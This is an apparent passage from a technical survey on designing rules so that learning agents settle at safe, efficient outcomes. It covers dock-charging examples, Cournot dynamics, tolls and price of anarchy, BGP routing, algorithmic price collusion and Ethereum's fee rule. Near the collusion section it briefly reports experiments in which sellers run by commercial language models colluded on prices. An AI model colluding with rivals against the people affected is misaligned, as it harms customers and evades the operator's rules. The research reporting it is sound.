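In Healy and Mathevet's mechanisms, every agent's message affects everyone's outcome, so all the messages have to reach a central point. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) adapts the idea to agents who receive messages only from the agents they are linked to in a network. With N agents, each message contains N + 1 numbers: the agent's own demand and an estimate of every agent's demand, including its own.

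Agents pass demands along the network by copying their neighbours' numbers, multiplied by a factor ξ slightly below 1, and they pay a penalty for copying wrongly. The scaling makes errors shrink as they travel. The formulas for outcomes and payments divide by the right power of ξ to recover the true demand. The resulting game is contractive, and its only equilibrium is efficient. The budget balances at equilibrium but not necessarily before the agents reach it.

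Sinha and Anastasopoulos simulate 31 agents on a tree-shaped network and on a denser random one. Play converges exponentially on both, and faster on the denser network. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because allowing for a wide range of preferences pushes the contraction factor ξ close to 1. For private goods on the tree, ξ is about 0.9998, which guarantees only that errors halve about every 3,800 rounds.

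### The dock with n fleets

With two fleets, the dock becomes strongly monotone and contractive at the same charge, k = 1. This is a coincidence that disappears when more fleets arrive. Suppose n fleets each pay ½k·x_i² and lose 2·x_i·x_j to every other fleet j. Fleet i earns

x_i − ½(1 + k)·x_i² − 2·x_i·Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

The matrix of slope changes has −(1 + k) on the diagonal and −2 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1 − k and −(k + 2n − 1), so the game is strongly monotone for k above 1 however many fleets there are. But each best response has a slope of −2/(1 + k) with respect to each of n − 1 rivals. The slopes add up to less than 1 in size only if

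k > 2n − 3,

which is 1 for two fleets and 17 for ten. No other way of measuring distance lowers this threshold, because an error that all the fleets share is multiplied by −2(n − 1)/(1 + k) every round.

Suppose ten fleets at k = 2 each send 0.001 more traffic than at equilibrium. Each sees an excess of 0.009 from the other nine and cuts its own traffic to 0.006 below equilibrium. All ten make this correction at once, so the error grows sixfold. If the fleets start at an empty dock, total traffic alternates between 0 and 3.33.

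The charge that settles ten fleets depends on how they adapt:

| How the ten fleets adapt | Charge needed |
|---|---|
| Best responses, one fleet at a time | k above 1 |
| Gradient steps of 0.05, all together | k between 1 and 21 |
| Any no-regret rule | k above 3, for all but a vanishing share of rounds |
| Best responses, all together | k above 17 |

An operator who knows only that the game is strongly monotone can't tell which of these charges to set. Best responders that move simultaneously need a far higher charge than no-regret learners do, but a charge above 21 would destabilise the gradient learners.

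At k = 3 and above, the dock is a version of the *Cournot model*, a familiar problem in economics in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls with total output. When k is exactly 3, the fleets' best responses match those in the standard version. Palander and Theocharis found that two firms converge, three oscillate indefinitely, and larger numbers are even less stable. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that firms best-responding simultaneously always end either at an equilibrium or in a two-round cycle, even if their costs differ. The fleets at k = 3 therefore can't become chaotic, but a two-round cycle may still exceed the traffic limit.

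Adding agents can sometimes help a game settle. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that if firms adjust in different ways, adding competitors can widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games with randomly drawn potentials. With two players and many actions, simultaneous best responses quickly fall into a cycle of length two, but in simulations with three or more players they usually reach an equilibrium.

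### Cheaper ways to settle ten fleets

The operator can often avoid a charge of 17 by changing how the fleets adapt. If it lets only m fleets change their bookings in any round, and every fleet gets regular turns, best responders settle when k exceeds both 1 and 2m − 3. With three fleets at a time, k only has to exceed 3. The charge on changes in traffic that settled the departure game also works here. At k = 2, an additional charge of ½c times the square of each fleet's change since the last round settles all ten fleets if c exceeds 7.5 and the fleets consider only the current round.

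The operator could also expand the dock as fleets join, so that each fleet's delay depends on average traffic. If each rival j lowers fleet i's payoff by (2/n)·x_i·x_j, the game is contractive at k = 1 for any number of fleets.

If the operator cares only about the limit of 1.2, it may not need the fleets to settle. At k = 8, no best response is above 1/9, so ten best-responding fleets never send more than about 1.11 in total, even though they alternate forever.

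These figures assume that every fleet delays every other. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, analyse the same form of payoff when agents affect only those they are linked to and best-respond one at a time in random order. Their stability condition, applied to the dock, is

2/(1 + k) < 1/|λ|,

where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by the agents that send anything in equilibrium. If all ten fleets delay one another, λ is −1 and k must exceed 1. If they form two groups of five and each fleet delays only the fleets in the other group, λ is −5 and k must exceed 9 for an equilibrium in which all ten are active to be stable. That is also the threshold for simultaneous best responses on this network, so taking turns doesn't reduce the charge.

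The eigenvalue doesn't fully determine how long convergence takes. Misiak and Dziubiński find that convergence time differs greatly between networks with the same eigenvalue. Play can seem to have settled in one part of a network until an inactive agent nearby becomes active and starts a new round of adjustments.

### Certificates from control theory

Control engineers use a continuous-time form of contraction, in which any two paths of a system approach each other exponentially. Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023) apply it to games in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*. Their test uses a matrix with −μ_i on the diagonal and ℓ_ij elsewhere, where μ_i measures how strongly agent i's payoff curves in its own action and ℓ_ij measures how strongly agent j's action shifts agent i's payoff slope. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, continuous gradient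 play contracts.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to the corresponding tests for agents who move gradually toward their best responses and for agents who jump to them simultaneously, so a single calculation covers all three. For the dock, this calculation again gives k > 2n − 3, even though continuous gradient play contracts for every k above 1. The test is too strict for gradient play because it measures only the size of the interactions. The departure game also fails the test, even though the two fleets' opposite reactions cancel.

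A system that passes the test is contracting, so it converges, tolerates some noise and delay, and can track an equilibrium that moves as conditions change.

*Small-Gain Nash* (Sharma, 2025) adds a search for the best way to measure distance, giving each agent a weight as in Rosen's condition. In one example, two agents have curvature 1, but one reacts to the other with strength 10 and the other reacts with strength 0.05. The unweighted monotonicity test fails badly. With one agent weighted 200 times as heavily as the other, continuous gradient play contracts at a rate of about 0.29, and the method certifies gradient steps of up to 0.20. Steps of up to about 1.17 are stable, so keeping to the certified range guarantees stability but slows convergence.

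To apply the method, the operator chooses a bounded region of joint actions, finds a lower bound on the curvatures and upper bounds on the interactions there, and searches for weights. The result is a proof only if those bounds hold everywhere in the region. Sharma allows either analytic bounds or estimates from sampled points, but sampling could miss a place where the interactions are stronger. Even while the weighted distance to equilibrium shrinks, actual traffic may temporarily move further from equilibrium.

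*Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives a related test for agents with private information. Each agent has a plan that sets its action for every value of that information. If a weighted version of the slope test holds for these plans, the feedback between agents shrinks geometrically with each round of responses.

The word "contractive" has another meaning in some of this work. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) uses it for games that satisfy a monotonicity condition. Best responses in these games may not be contractions. In a congestion game that meets the strict form of the condition, the paper compares two continuous-time learners. One converges to the Nash equilibrium, while the other, a version of the replicator dynamic that gradually forgets old payoffs, converges exponentially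 to a different point. An operator whose neighbours learn in the second way would have to check that the point they reach is safe.

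## What convergence costs in expressiveness and efficiency

Rules that make learning neighbours settle can have up to three drawbacks. They may remove outcomes, as the exclusive auction does by never letting the fleets share the dock within a round. They may work only for some preferences, as with the contractive mechanisms for sharing the dock's costs, which need bounds on how quickly each fleet's value for extra hours falls. Or they may lose value or money, as when a quadratic charge cuts the dock's total value from 0.5 to 0.2. An operator can often trade one drawback for another, but several theorems show that it must sometimes accept at least one.

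### Truthful rules without payments

Suppose three fleets must choose one opening plan for the dock (early, midday or late), and the operator can't charge anyone. The plan with the most first-choice votes wins, and early wins ties. Fleet 1 ranks early first, fleet 2 ranks midday first, and fleet 3 prefers late, then midday, then early. If all three are honest, each plan gets one vote and early wins. Fleet 3 does better by claiming to prefer midday, which then wins with two votes.

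Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Novikov dates to 1973–1975, covers every rule that picks an outcome from the agents' rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and the agents may hold any rankings, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the same agent always gets its favourite.

The operator can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its assumptions. If the operator offers only two plans, majority voting is strategy-proof, but the fleets can no longer choose the third. If the operator picks a fleet at random and adopts the plan that fleet ranks first, honest reporting is again a dominant strategy, but the rule never chooses a compromise that everyone ranks second.

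The operator can also restrict preferences. Suppose each fleet has a favourite opening hour and likes other hours less the further they are from it. The operator can then open the dock at the median of the three reported hours, and no fleet gains by misreporting. A fleet whose favourite is earlier than the median can change the result only by reporting an hour later than the median, which makes the dock open even later. But this guarantee doesn't cover a fleet that would accept an early or a late opening but not a midday one.

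### Truthful rules with payments

VCG avoids dictatorship by using money. It assumes that each agent's payoff is its value for the outcome minus what it pays, which excludes most of the rankings that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. But the payments generally don't sum to zero. In the late 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that when values can vary freely enough, no mechanism can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, always maximise total value and always balance its budget.

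Two fleets are enough to see why. Suppose each has a private value between 0 and 0.5 for exclusive use of the dock, and the fleet with the higher value should get it. Total value W is then the larger of v1 and v2. Every truthful rule that achieves this leaves each fleet with W minus a term that depends only on the other fleet's report. If the payments cancel, the two payoffs must add up to W, so

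W = h1(v2) + h2(v1),

where h1 and h2 are those two terms. Raising v1 from 0 to 0.5 would then have to increase W by the same amount whatever v2 is. In fact it increases W by 0.5 when v2 is 0 and by nothing when v2 is 0.5.

This costs the fleets money, but it wastes value only if the money goes to nobody who can use it well. An operator running the dock as a business can keep it as income. If the fleets own the dock jointly, they have to give money to an outsider, though three or more fleets can recover part of it. The operator pays each of the n fleets 1/n of the revenue that the auction would have raised without that fleet, an amount the fleet can't influence. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the winner pays 0.4 and the rebates total 0.333.

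Trading a right that someone already holds is harder still. Suppose fleet 1 has a reservation that fleet 2 may value more. Each fleet knows only its own value, and the two values are drawn independently from continuous, overlapping ranges. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can guarantee that the fleets trade exactly when fleet 2 values the reservation more, unless it uses a subsidy or forces someone to take part. This holds even if honest reporting only has to be each fleet's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the other.

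If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, perfect trading creates an average gain of 1/6 per round. Under VCG, fleet 2 pays fleet 1's value and fleet 1 receives fleet 2's value, so the operator pays a subsidy equal to the entire gain. The best mechanism without a subsidy trades only when fleet 2's value exceeds fleet 1's by at least ¼, which captures about 84% of the possible gain. A fixed price of ½, which each fleet accepts or refuses, captures 75% but gives both fleets a dominant strategy.

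### The extra cost of obvious strategy-proofness

Li's stronger standard of obvious strategy-proofness excludes more outcomes. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed this in 2018 for matching problems, such as assigning fleets to loading bays whose owners rank the fleets. A matching is *stable* if no fleet and bay both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In the *deferred acceptance* procedure, fleets apply to bays in order of preference, and each bay keeps its best applicant until a better one applies. The resulting matching is stable, and honesty is a dominant strategy for the fleets.

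Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof for either side. Such mechanisms do exist when the bays' rankings are similar enough. For example, if every bay ranks the fleets in the same order, the operator can let the fleets choose in that order, and each fleet obviously does best by taking its favourite remaining bay. An operator who wants obvious strategy-proofness must therefore either accept unstable matchings or limit how the bays may rank the fleets.

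### The worst and best equilibria

With a potential game, an operator can let neighbours choose their own actions, but they may reach a poor equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's value to the highest possible value. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both ratios are at most 1 for values; for costs, they are at least 1 and lower is better. At the uncharged dock, the equilibria have total values of ½, ½ and 1/9, so the price of anarchy is 2/9 and the price of stability is 1.

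Designers often have to fix the rules before they know the details of the game, so they calculate these ratios for the worst game that could arise. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) does this for agents that each choose one resource from their own list. A chosen resource yields its value only once, however many agents choose it. The designer rewards each agent with the value of its resource times f(j), where j is the number of agents that chose that resource.

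Rewarding marginal contributions means setting f(1) = 1 and every other f(j) = 0. Suppose fleet 1 can serve site A or site B, each worth 1, and fleet 2 can serve A or stay idle. The best outcome, with fleet 1 at B and fleet 2 at A, is worth 2. But if fleet 1 is at A and fleet 2 is idle, fleet 1 gains nothing by moving to B, and fleet 2 gains nothing by joining fleet 1 at A. They can stay that way indefinitely, producing only 1.

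Setting f(2) = ½ solves this problem. Fleet 2 joins fleet 1 at A to earn ½, and fleet 1 then moves to B to earn 1. But the same reward is inefficient if fleet 1 can serve only A, and fleet 2 can serve either A or a site worth 0.49. Fleet 2 prefers to duplicate fleet 1's work for ½, so even the best equilibrium produces 1 instead of 1.49.

| Reward rule | Guaranteed share of the best value, worst equilibrium | Guaranteed share, best equilibrium |
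|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 50% | 100% |
| A compromise between the rules above and below | 60% | 75% |
| The rule that maximises the worst-case guarantee | 63% | 63% |

The last row is a rule that Martin Gairing published in 2009. The 63% is 1 − 1/e, and when every agent has the same options, no fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, for any f that never increases with j, raising the guarantee for the worst equilibrium above 50% always lowers the guarantee for the best one.

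Giving agents more information removes the trade-off. In the improved design, an agent receives its marginal contribution if the best uncovered resource on its own list is at least as good as any uncovered resource available to the agents connected to it by overlapping options. Otherwise it receives Gairing's reward. This guarantees 63% of the optimum at the worst equilibrium and 100% at the best.

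Guarantees also improve when duplicated effort is less wasteful. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) obtains a price of anarchy of 1 − c/e, where c measures how sharply the value added by each extra agent can fall. The covering problem has c = 1, and c is 0 if each agent adds as much as the one before. At c = ½ the guarantee is about 82%.

This research mainly concerns engineered agents, such as drones, whose objectives the designer can write directly. An operator dealing with outside fleets would instead have to pay the rewards in money, though under both marginal contributions and Gairing's rule the payments for a resource never exceed its value.

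### Tolls that make things worse

Charging users for the harm they cause can make the equilibrium efficient when each user is negligibly small, as on Sandholm's roads. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) restates this standard result. With a few large users, however, the same principle can create bad equilibria.

Suppose two trucks can each use a north or a south gate, and a truck waits one minute for every truck at its gate, including itself. Truck 1 is near the north gate, truck 2 is near the south gate, and reaching the far gate takes an extra 1.5 minutes. Ideally, each uses its near gate and spends 1 minute. If both use their far gates, each spends 2.5 minutes. Without tolls, either truck would then switch to its near gate, since sharing it with the other truck takes only 2 minutes.

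Now suppose the operator charges a truck that shares a gate a toll equivalent to one minute, the delay it causes the other truck. Sharing now costs the equivalent of three minutes, so neither truck switches. The ideal outcome is still an equilibrium, but the toll has added another in which the trucks take 2.5 times as long as they need to.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how bad equilibria can get when the delay at each resource is a polynomial in the number of users. It uses a linear program to find the best *local* toll, which depends only on the delay function of the resource it applies to.

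| Highest power in the delay function | No toll | Charge for harm | Best local toll | Best local toll that ignores traffic | Toll using information about the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.452 | 89.41 | 52 |

The table lists prices of anarchy for costs. Charging users for the harm they cause gives a worse guarantee than charging nothing, while local tolls do almost as well as tolls that require knowledge of every route and user. Paccagnan and colleagues note that the worse guarantee for harm charges is consistent with the results for large populations. Those charges become optimal if the network stays fixed while the number of users grows, but the worst cases in the table use networks that grow with the number of users.

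Their bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so they limit the long-run average cost of no-regret users even if those users never settle. An operator who cares only about average delay may not need convergence, but the bounds don't guarantee that traffic stays below a safety limit in every round.

### How much the ratios mean

The trucks' bad equilibrium gets worse as the detour gets longer, until the detour reaches 2 minutes and the ratio reaches 3, the limit in the table. At that point each truck is indifferent between staying at its far gate and switching. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome.

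The *stability margin* of an equilibrium measures how firmly agents hold to it. It is the sum of what each agent would lose by switching alone to its action in the best outcome, divided by the total cost at equilibrium, excluding tolls. With a 1.5-minute detour, each truck would lose half a minute by switching and their total time is 5 minutes, so the margin is 0.2. For these two trucks, the ratio of equilibrium cost to best cost is 3/(1 + margin). Hill and colleagues give a linear program that bounds the ratio for any required margin.

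Piliouras and colleagues argue that learners would rarely reach the equilibria that determine these ratios. In the standard worst-case examples for congestion games, they show that smooth learning dynamics that start almost anywhere lead away from the worst pure equilibrium. The trucks behave similarly near the limit. With a 2-minute detour, a truck strictly prefers its near gate if there is any chance that the other truck will use its own near gate. With a 1.5-minute detour, that chance has to exceed one in eight. But trucks that best-respond to the last round would stay at their far gates with the 1.5-minute detour, so an operator can't ignore bad equilibria without knowing how its neighbours learn.

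The ratios also depend on how the analyst writes the costs. Adding an unavoidable 10-minute drive for both trucks leaves their incentives unchanged but lowers the ratio at the bad equilibrium from 2.5 to 25/22, or about 1.14. The usual limit of 2.5 for linear delays without tolls requires a delay function ax + b in which neither a nor b is negative. Piliouras and colleagues point out that a delay of 2x − 1 fails this condition, even though it is positive whenever anyone uses the resource. If the theory allows such functions, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even for two agents with two options each. In their example, each agent's cost is 1 at one equilibrium and w at another, where w can be arbitrarily large.

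The ratios are therefore more useful for comparing tolls within one model than for predicting losses at a particular site. An operator that knows its own game can calculate the value at each equilibrium directly.

### The dock designs compared

| Design | Traffic once settled | Total value | Who receives it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive auction | 1 for the winner, 0 for the other | 0.5 | the operator, if bids are truthful | no sharing within a round |
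| Charge for harm, 2·x1·x2 per fleet | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | the fleet that gets the dock | the rules don't determine which fleet wins |
| Quadratic charge, k = 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.06 for each fleet, 0.08 for the operator | 0.3 of lost value |
| Promised payments | (1, 0) | 0.5 | fleet 1 | the operator pays nothing once play settles but must be able to pay about 0.5 |

In return for the lost value, the quadratic charge settles best-responding fleets from any starting point, which the charge for harm does not.

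The quadratic charge loses so much value because it applies the same rule to both fleets. Under symmetric rules, swapping the fleets' traffic at one equilibrium gives another equilibrium, so if there is only one, both fleets must send the same amount x. Total value is then 2x − 5x², which reaches its maximum of 0.2 at x = 0.2. No symmetric charge that leaves a single equilibrium in fixed traffic levels can do better than the quadratic charge.

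Fleets earn more under the other designs because one fleet gets the dock. An operator with the authority to charge can achieve the same by centring the quadratic charge on (1, 0). If it then swaps the roles every round, fleets that consider only the current round each average ¼, but the operator can no longer let the fleets decide who goes first.

### Internet routing

Internet routing is a practical example of restrictions on preferences. Many thousands of independently run networks find routes to one another through the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP). Each network chooses its favourite among the routes its neighbours announce, then announces its choice to others, so the networks are playing repeated best response without a common clock.

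Internet routing doesn't always settle. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) gives an example in which networks 1 and 2 both have direct links to a destination, but each prefers to go through the other. If both start with the direct route, both switch to the indirect one. Each then finds that the other no longer offers a direct route, so both switch back. They can alternate forever if they keep switching at the same time, even though there are two stable outcomes.

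Gao and Rexford prevent this with conditions based on business relationships. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while *peers* carry traffic between their customers without charge. The conditions are:

- No network is its own provider through a chain of customers and providers.
- Each network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- Each network announces all its routes to its customers, but announces only its own and its customers' routes to peers and providers.

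Routing then provably has one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point, whatever order the networks move in, as long as each keeps getting a turn. This remains true if links or networks fail.

The proof first shows that customer routes settle from the bottom of the hierarchy up, because a network's customer routes depend only on networks below it. A network with a customer route never switches to one through a peer or provider. The remaining networks then settle from the top down, because their providers have already settled and their peers offer them only customer routes, which have also settled.

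Checking whether a set of policies can settle is NP-complete without these conditions, even for someone who knows every policy. When the conditions hold, a public registry needs only a record of each network's providers, which it can quickly check for cycles. Gao and Rexford also show that networks can give peer routes the same priority as customer routes if grouping peers together creates no cycles in the hierarchy.

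The networks lose some freedom in return. In the example, if networks 1 and 2 are both providers of the destination, each must use its direct route, even if it would prefer to go through the other. Networks can still rank their customer routes in any order, and likewise their other routes. The preference condition also suits their finances, since a provider doesn't pay its customers to carry traffic. But *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021) cites research showing that most routes BGP selects have a better alternative by measures such as bandwidth, latency or data loss.

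Most networks seem to follow the preference condition. *On Inferring and Characterizing Internet Routing Policies* finds the expected preference for customer routes in routing data. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) cites a survey in which 80% of network operators preferred customer routes to all others. The exceptions included content providers that chose short peer routes over longer customer routes.

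Some departures from the Gao-Rexford conditions come from standard features of BGP. A customer can tag a route to ask its provider to give it lower priority, and the provider may then prefer a peer's route to the customer's. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can exploit policies like these to cause floods of routing updates. Stöger explains that BGP's existing delays only slow the oscillations and can also block legitimate changes. The paper proposes checking policies against the Gao-Rexford conditions, which would reduce network operators' control over traffic.

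Even where routing settles, a network may gain by lying about its routes. *Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) gives an example that satisfies the Gao-Rexford conditions. Network m prefers to reach the destination through network 1's direct link, but network 1 prefers to go through network 2. So m falsely tells network 2 that m has its own direct route to the destination. Network 2 switches to that route, and network 1, which no longer prefers to go through network 2, uses its direct link.

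*Route verification*, for example by cryptographic signatures, lets a network check that a route is available to the neighbour announcing it. Levin and colleagues prove that with verification, no network can get a better route by departing from BGP's procedure while the others follow it. A group of networks can't do so either without making one of its own members worse off. Networks can still lie about their preferences or hide routes, but they gain nothing by it. The result requires no payments and holds under a more general condition than Gao and Rexford's.

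Without payments, the stable outcome can have a very low total value, even though it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other set of routes would help one network without hurting another. A network in the middle may value two routes almost equally, while the connection's whole value to many other networks depends on which one it chooses. With n networks, one can always get at least 1/n of the highest possible total by giving a single network its most valuable route. Levin and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a substantially better share can require exponentially many messages, even under the Gao-Rexford conditions.

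## Foresight, side deals and owners who instruct their agents falsely

The theorems behind these designs apply to the interface game as the operator defines it. They mostly assume that agents treat each round separately and pursue their owners' true payoffs, that the rules stay fixed, and that no money changes hands outside the rules. Neighbours often have good reason to violate these assumptions, and the operator violates them too if it sets prices from past behaviour.

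### Agents that look ahead

A strictly dominant action is best for the current round, but in a repeated game the rival can react later, and its reaction may matter more than the current payoff.

Suppose both fleets value exclusive use of the dock at 0.5. The operator runs second-price auctions, with a staircase auction in a random 1% of rounds so that truthful bidding is strictly dominant. If both fleets are truthful, the winner of a second-price round pays 0.5 and gains nothing. Each fleet then averages 0.000625 per round, all of it from the staircase rounds. The fleets could instead take turns, one bidding 0.5 and the other 0, for as long as both keep to the arrangement. Each would average about 0.25 per round. A fleet gives up 0.000625 by bidding 0 on its rival's turn, then earns almost 0.5 on its own turn in the next round. It would prefer truthful bidding only if it valued the next round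 at less than about 1/800 of the current one.

Running the staircase auction more often doesn't stop fleets from agreeing to underbid. A fleet that bids x below its value loses x²/4 in a staircase round, but saves its rival x in a second-price round. However rare the second-price rounds are, both fleets gain from trading this favour if x is small enough. Running only staircase auctions would stop the trade, because a fleet's payoff in them doesn't depend on its rival's bid, but the dock would then stand empty in half of all rounds.

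Under the *folk theorem* of repeated games, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if agents care enough about the future and each earns more than its rivals could hold it down to. At the uncharged dock, the fleets could repeat a schedule of (1, 0) four times, (0, 1) four times and (1, 1) once. Each earns ½ over the nine rounds. If one fleet departs from the schedule, both switch permanently to the equilibrium in which that fleet sends nothing and earns nothing. Patient fleets therefore have no reason to depart, and traffic reaches 2 every ninth round. The fleets would earn more without the overload, so this outcome is unlikely, but a proof that covers only single-round equilibria, all of which are safe, doesn't rule it out.

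The best-known evidence that software can learn such arrangements comes from simulated markets. Calvano and colleagues had pairs of sellers set prices by Q-learning. For each price it might charge and each pair of prices from the previous round, such a seller estimates

profit now + δ × (value of the situation that follows),

where δ is the weight it puts on the future. The sellers had no way to communicate, yet Nisan and Zerah report that they typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

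A numerical example shows what a seller gives up by cutting its price. Suppose a unit costs 1 to make, and seller i's share of customers is

e^(4(2 − p_i)) / (e^(4(2 − p1)) + e^(4(2 − p2)) + 1).

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 0.34 each |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 0.41 for the cheaper seller |

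A seller who undercuts gains about 0.07 once. If the rival then returns permanently to the competitive price, the seller loses about 0.11 in every later round, so undercutting is profitable only if the discount factor δ is below about 0.39.

Remembering past prices isn't enough to make sellers collude. Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding agents can keep a separate learning state for every pair of past prices and still end up near the competitive price. Whether agents collude depends on their objective. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and count the war against the cut, whereas a domination-avoiding agent can't keep choosing an action that does worse now, even if it leads to gains later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their theorem and expect that it won't apply to sufficiently clever agents. They also cite experiments by Fish and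 colleagues in which sellers run by commercial language models colluded in the same kind of market.

An operator can make side deals harder for fleets to enforce by hiding bids or changing which fleets compete with each other. However, fleets may converge more slowly when they can't see each other's bids. It is safer to use a proof that doesn't depend on bids. In the exclusive auction, colluding fleets take the operator's revenue but never send more than 1 in total.

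### Prices that respond to past bids

Foresight matters even for a fleet without rivals if the operator learns from its bids. A *reserve price* is the lowest price at which a seller will sell. Suppose one fleet, with a value of 0.5, bids for the dock, and the operator sets each round's reserve at 80% of the previous bid. If the fleet always bids 0.5, it pays a reserve of 0.4 and earns 0.1 per round, or 1 over ten rounds. If it instead bids exactly the reserve each round, starting from 0.4, it still wins every time, and the price falls by a fifth each round. It earns about 3.2 over ten rounds this way, so the sequence of auctions is not truthful even though each auction is truthful by itself.

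Regret compares a fleet's bids with other bids at the reserves the fleet actually faced. It leaves out the lower reserves that other bids would have brought about, so it doesn't measure the missed opportunity. A no-regret fleet may therefore bid 0.5 indefinitely, while a fleet that plans ahead does not.

The operator could base each fleet's reserve only on the other fleets' bids. A fleet then can't lower its own reserve, but it may bid high to push a rival's reserve above the rival's value. With many fleets, each has less influence over its rivals' reserves.

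A large working example of an adaptive price is the fee rule of Ethereum, a blockchain whose users pay to have transactions included in the next block. A reform called EIP-1559 introduced a base fee b, which the protocol updates after every block:

b_(n+1) = b_n · (1 + d·(g_n − T)/T).

Here g_n is the size of block n, T is the target size, and d is 0.125. Blocks can hold at most 2T, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%.

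In *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) prove that the fee converges if d is small enough, and that for larger d it can become chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke under a wide range of conditions. The threshold depends on demand. Suppose enough transactions arrive for each block to fill it. If users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fee settles at 0.5. If they are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the fee that meets the target is 0.95, but close to it each update multiplies the error by 1 − 19d, which is −1.375 when d is 0.125. The fee then keeps jumping between about 0.88 and 1.01, and full blocks alternate with blocks less than 15% full. The users in this example don't learn or plan, so the instability comes entirely from the operator's rule. A d below about 0.105 would remove it.

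*Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) shows that average block size is much better behaved. The fee stays within bounds, so its rises and falls cancel out in the long run. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.984, so keeping the fee level takes slightly more full blocks than empty ones. In the most extreme case, 53.1% of blocks are full, which makes the average block about 6.3% larger than the target. Actual blocks averaged about 2.9% over target at first, and about 2.0% over after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks. If an empty block instead divided the fee by 1.125, and the fee changes for partly full blocks were adjusted to match, average size would meet the target exactly, even if the fee never settled.

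A safety proof would instead have to rely on the hard limit of 2T, which holds for every block however the fee changes. Both analyses also assume that users bid their true values, but a large user might hold back transactions from one block to lower the fee for the next.

*Dynamic truthful mechanisms* are designed for agents who plan ahead. The best-known one, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, extends VCG to many rounds. In each round, agents report their current information, and the operator chooses the plan with the highest expected total value over all remaining rounds. The operator then charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others, now and later.

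Suppose the dock has one slot today and one tomorrow. Fleet 1 wants today's slot and values it at 0.5. Fleet 2 needs either slot and values it at 0.4. Fleet 3 will arrive tomorrow and value that day's slot at 0.3. The best plan serves fleet 1 today and fleet 2 tomorrow. The other two fleets would get a total of 0.7 without fleet 1 and get 0.4 with it, so fleet 1 pays the difference of 0.3. In separate second-price auctions, fleet 2 would gain by bidding less than 0.4 today, because it can get tomorrow's slot for 0.3. The dynamic mechanism accounts for that option, so fleet 2 can report its value honestly.

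This protection is weaker than dominance, because honesty is each agent's best choice only if the others are honest too. The operator must also know how values are likely to change and which agents are likely to arrive. The result describes an equilibrium, so it doesn't establish that learning software will learn to report honestly. A simpler remedy is to set prices for long periods and fix the dates and terms of any changes in advance, so that bids can't affect them.

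### Owners who give their agents false goals

An agent that never looks ahead may still have an owner who does. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who each enter payoffs into a no-regret agent and then leave it to play. They show that an owner can gain by entering false payoffs, even if the owner has a strictly dominant action.

In a version of their example, owner 1's agent chooses top or bottom and owner 2's agent chooses left or right. Each cell gives owner 1's true payoff, then owner 2's. Owner 2's payoffs in the bottom row could be any two numbers below 4 that differ by 1.

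| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

With true payoffs, owner 1 always earns one more from bottom than from top, so its agent learns to play bottom. The other agent responds with left, and owner 1 gets 2.

Now owner 1 tells its agent that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. Neither of the agent's actions is dominant any more. It is indifferent between them when the other agent plays left with probability q, where

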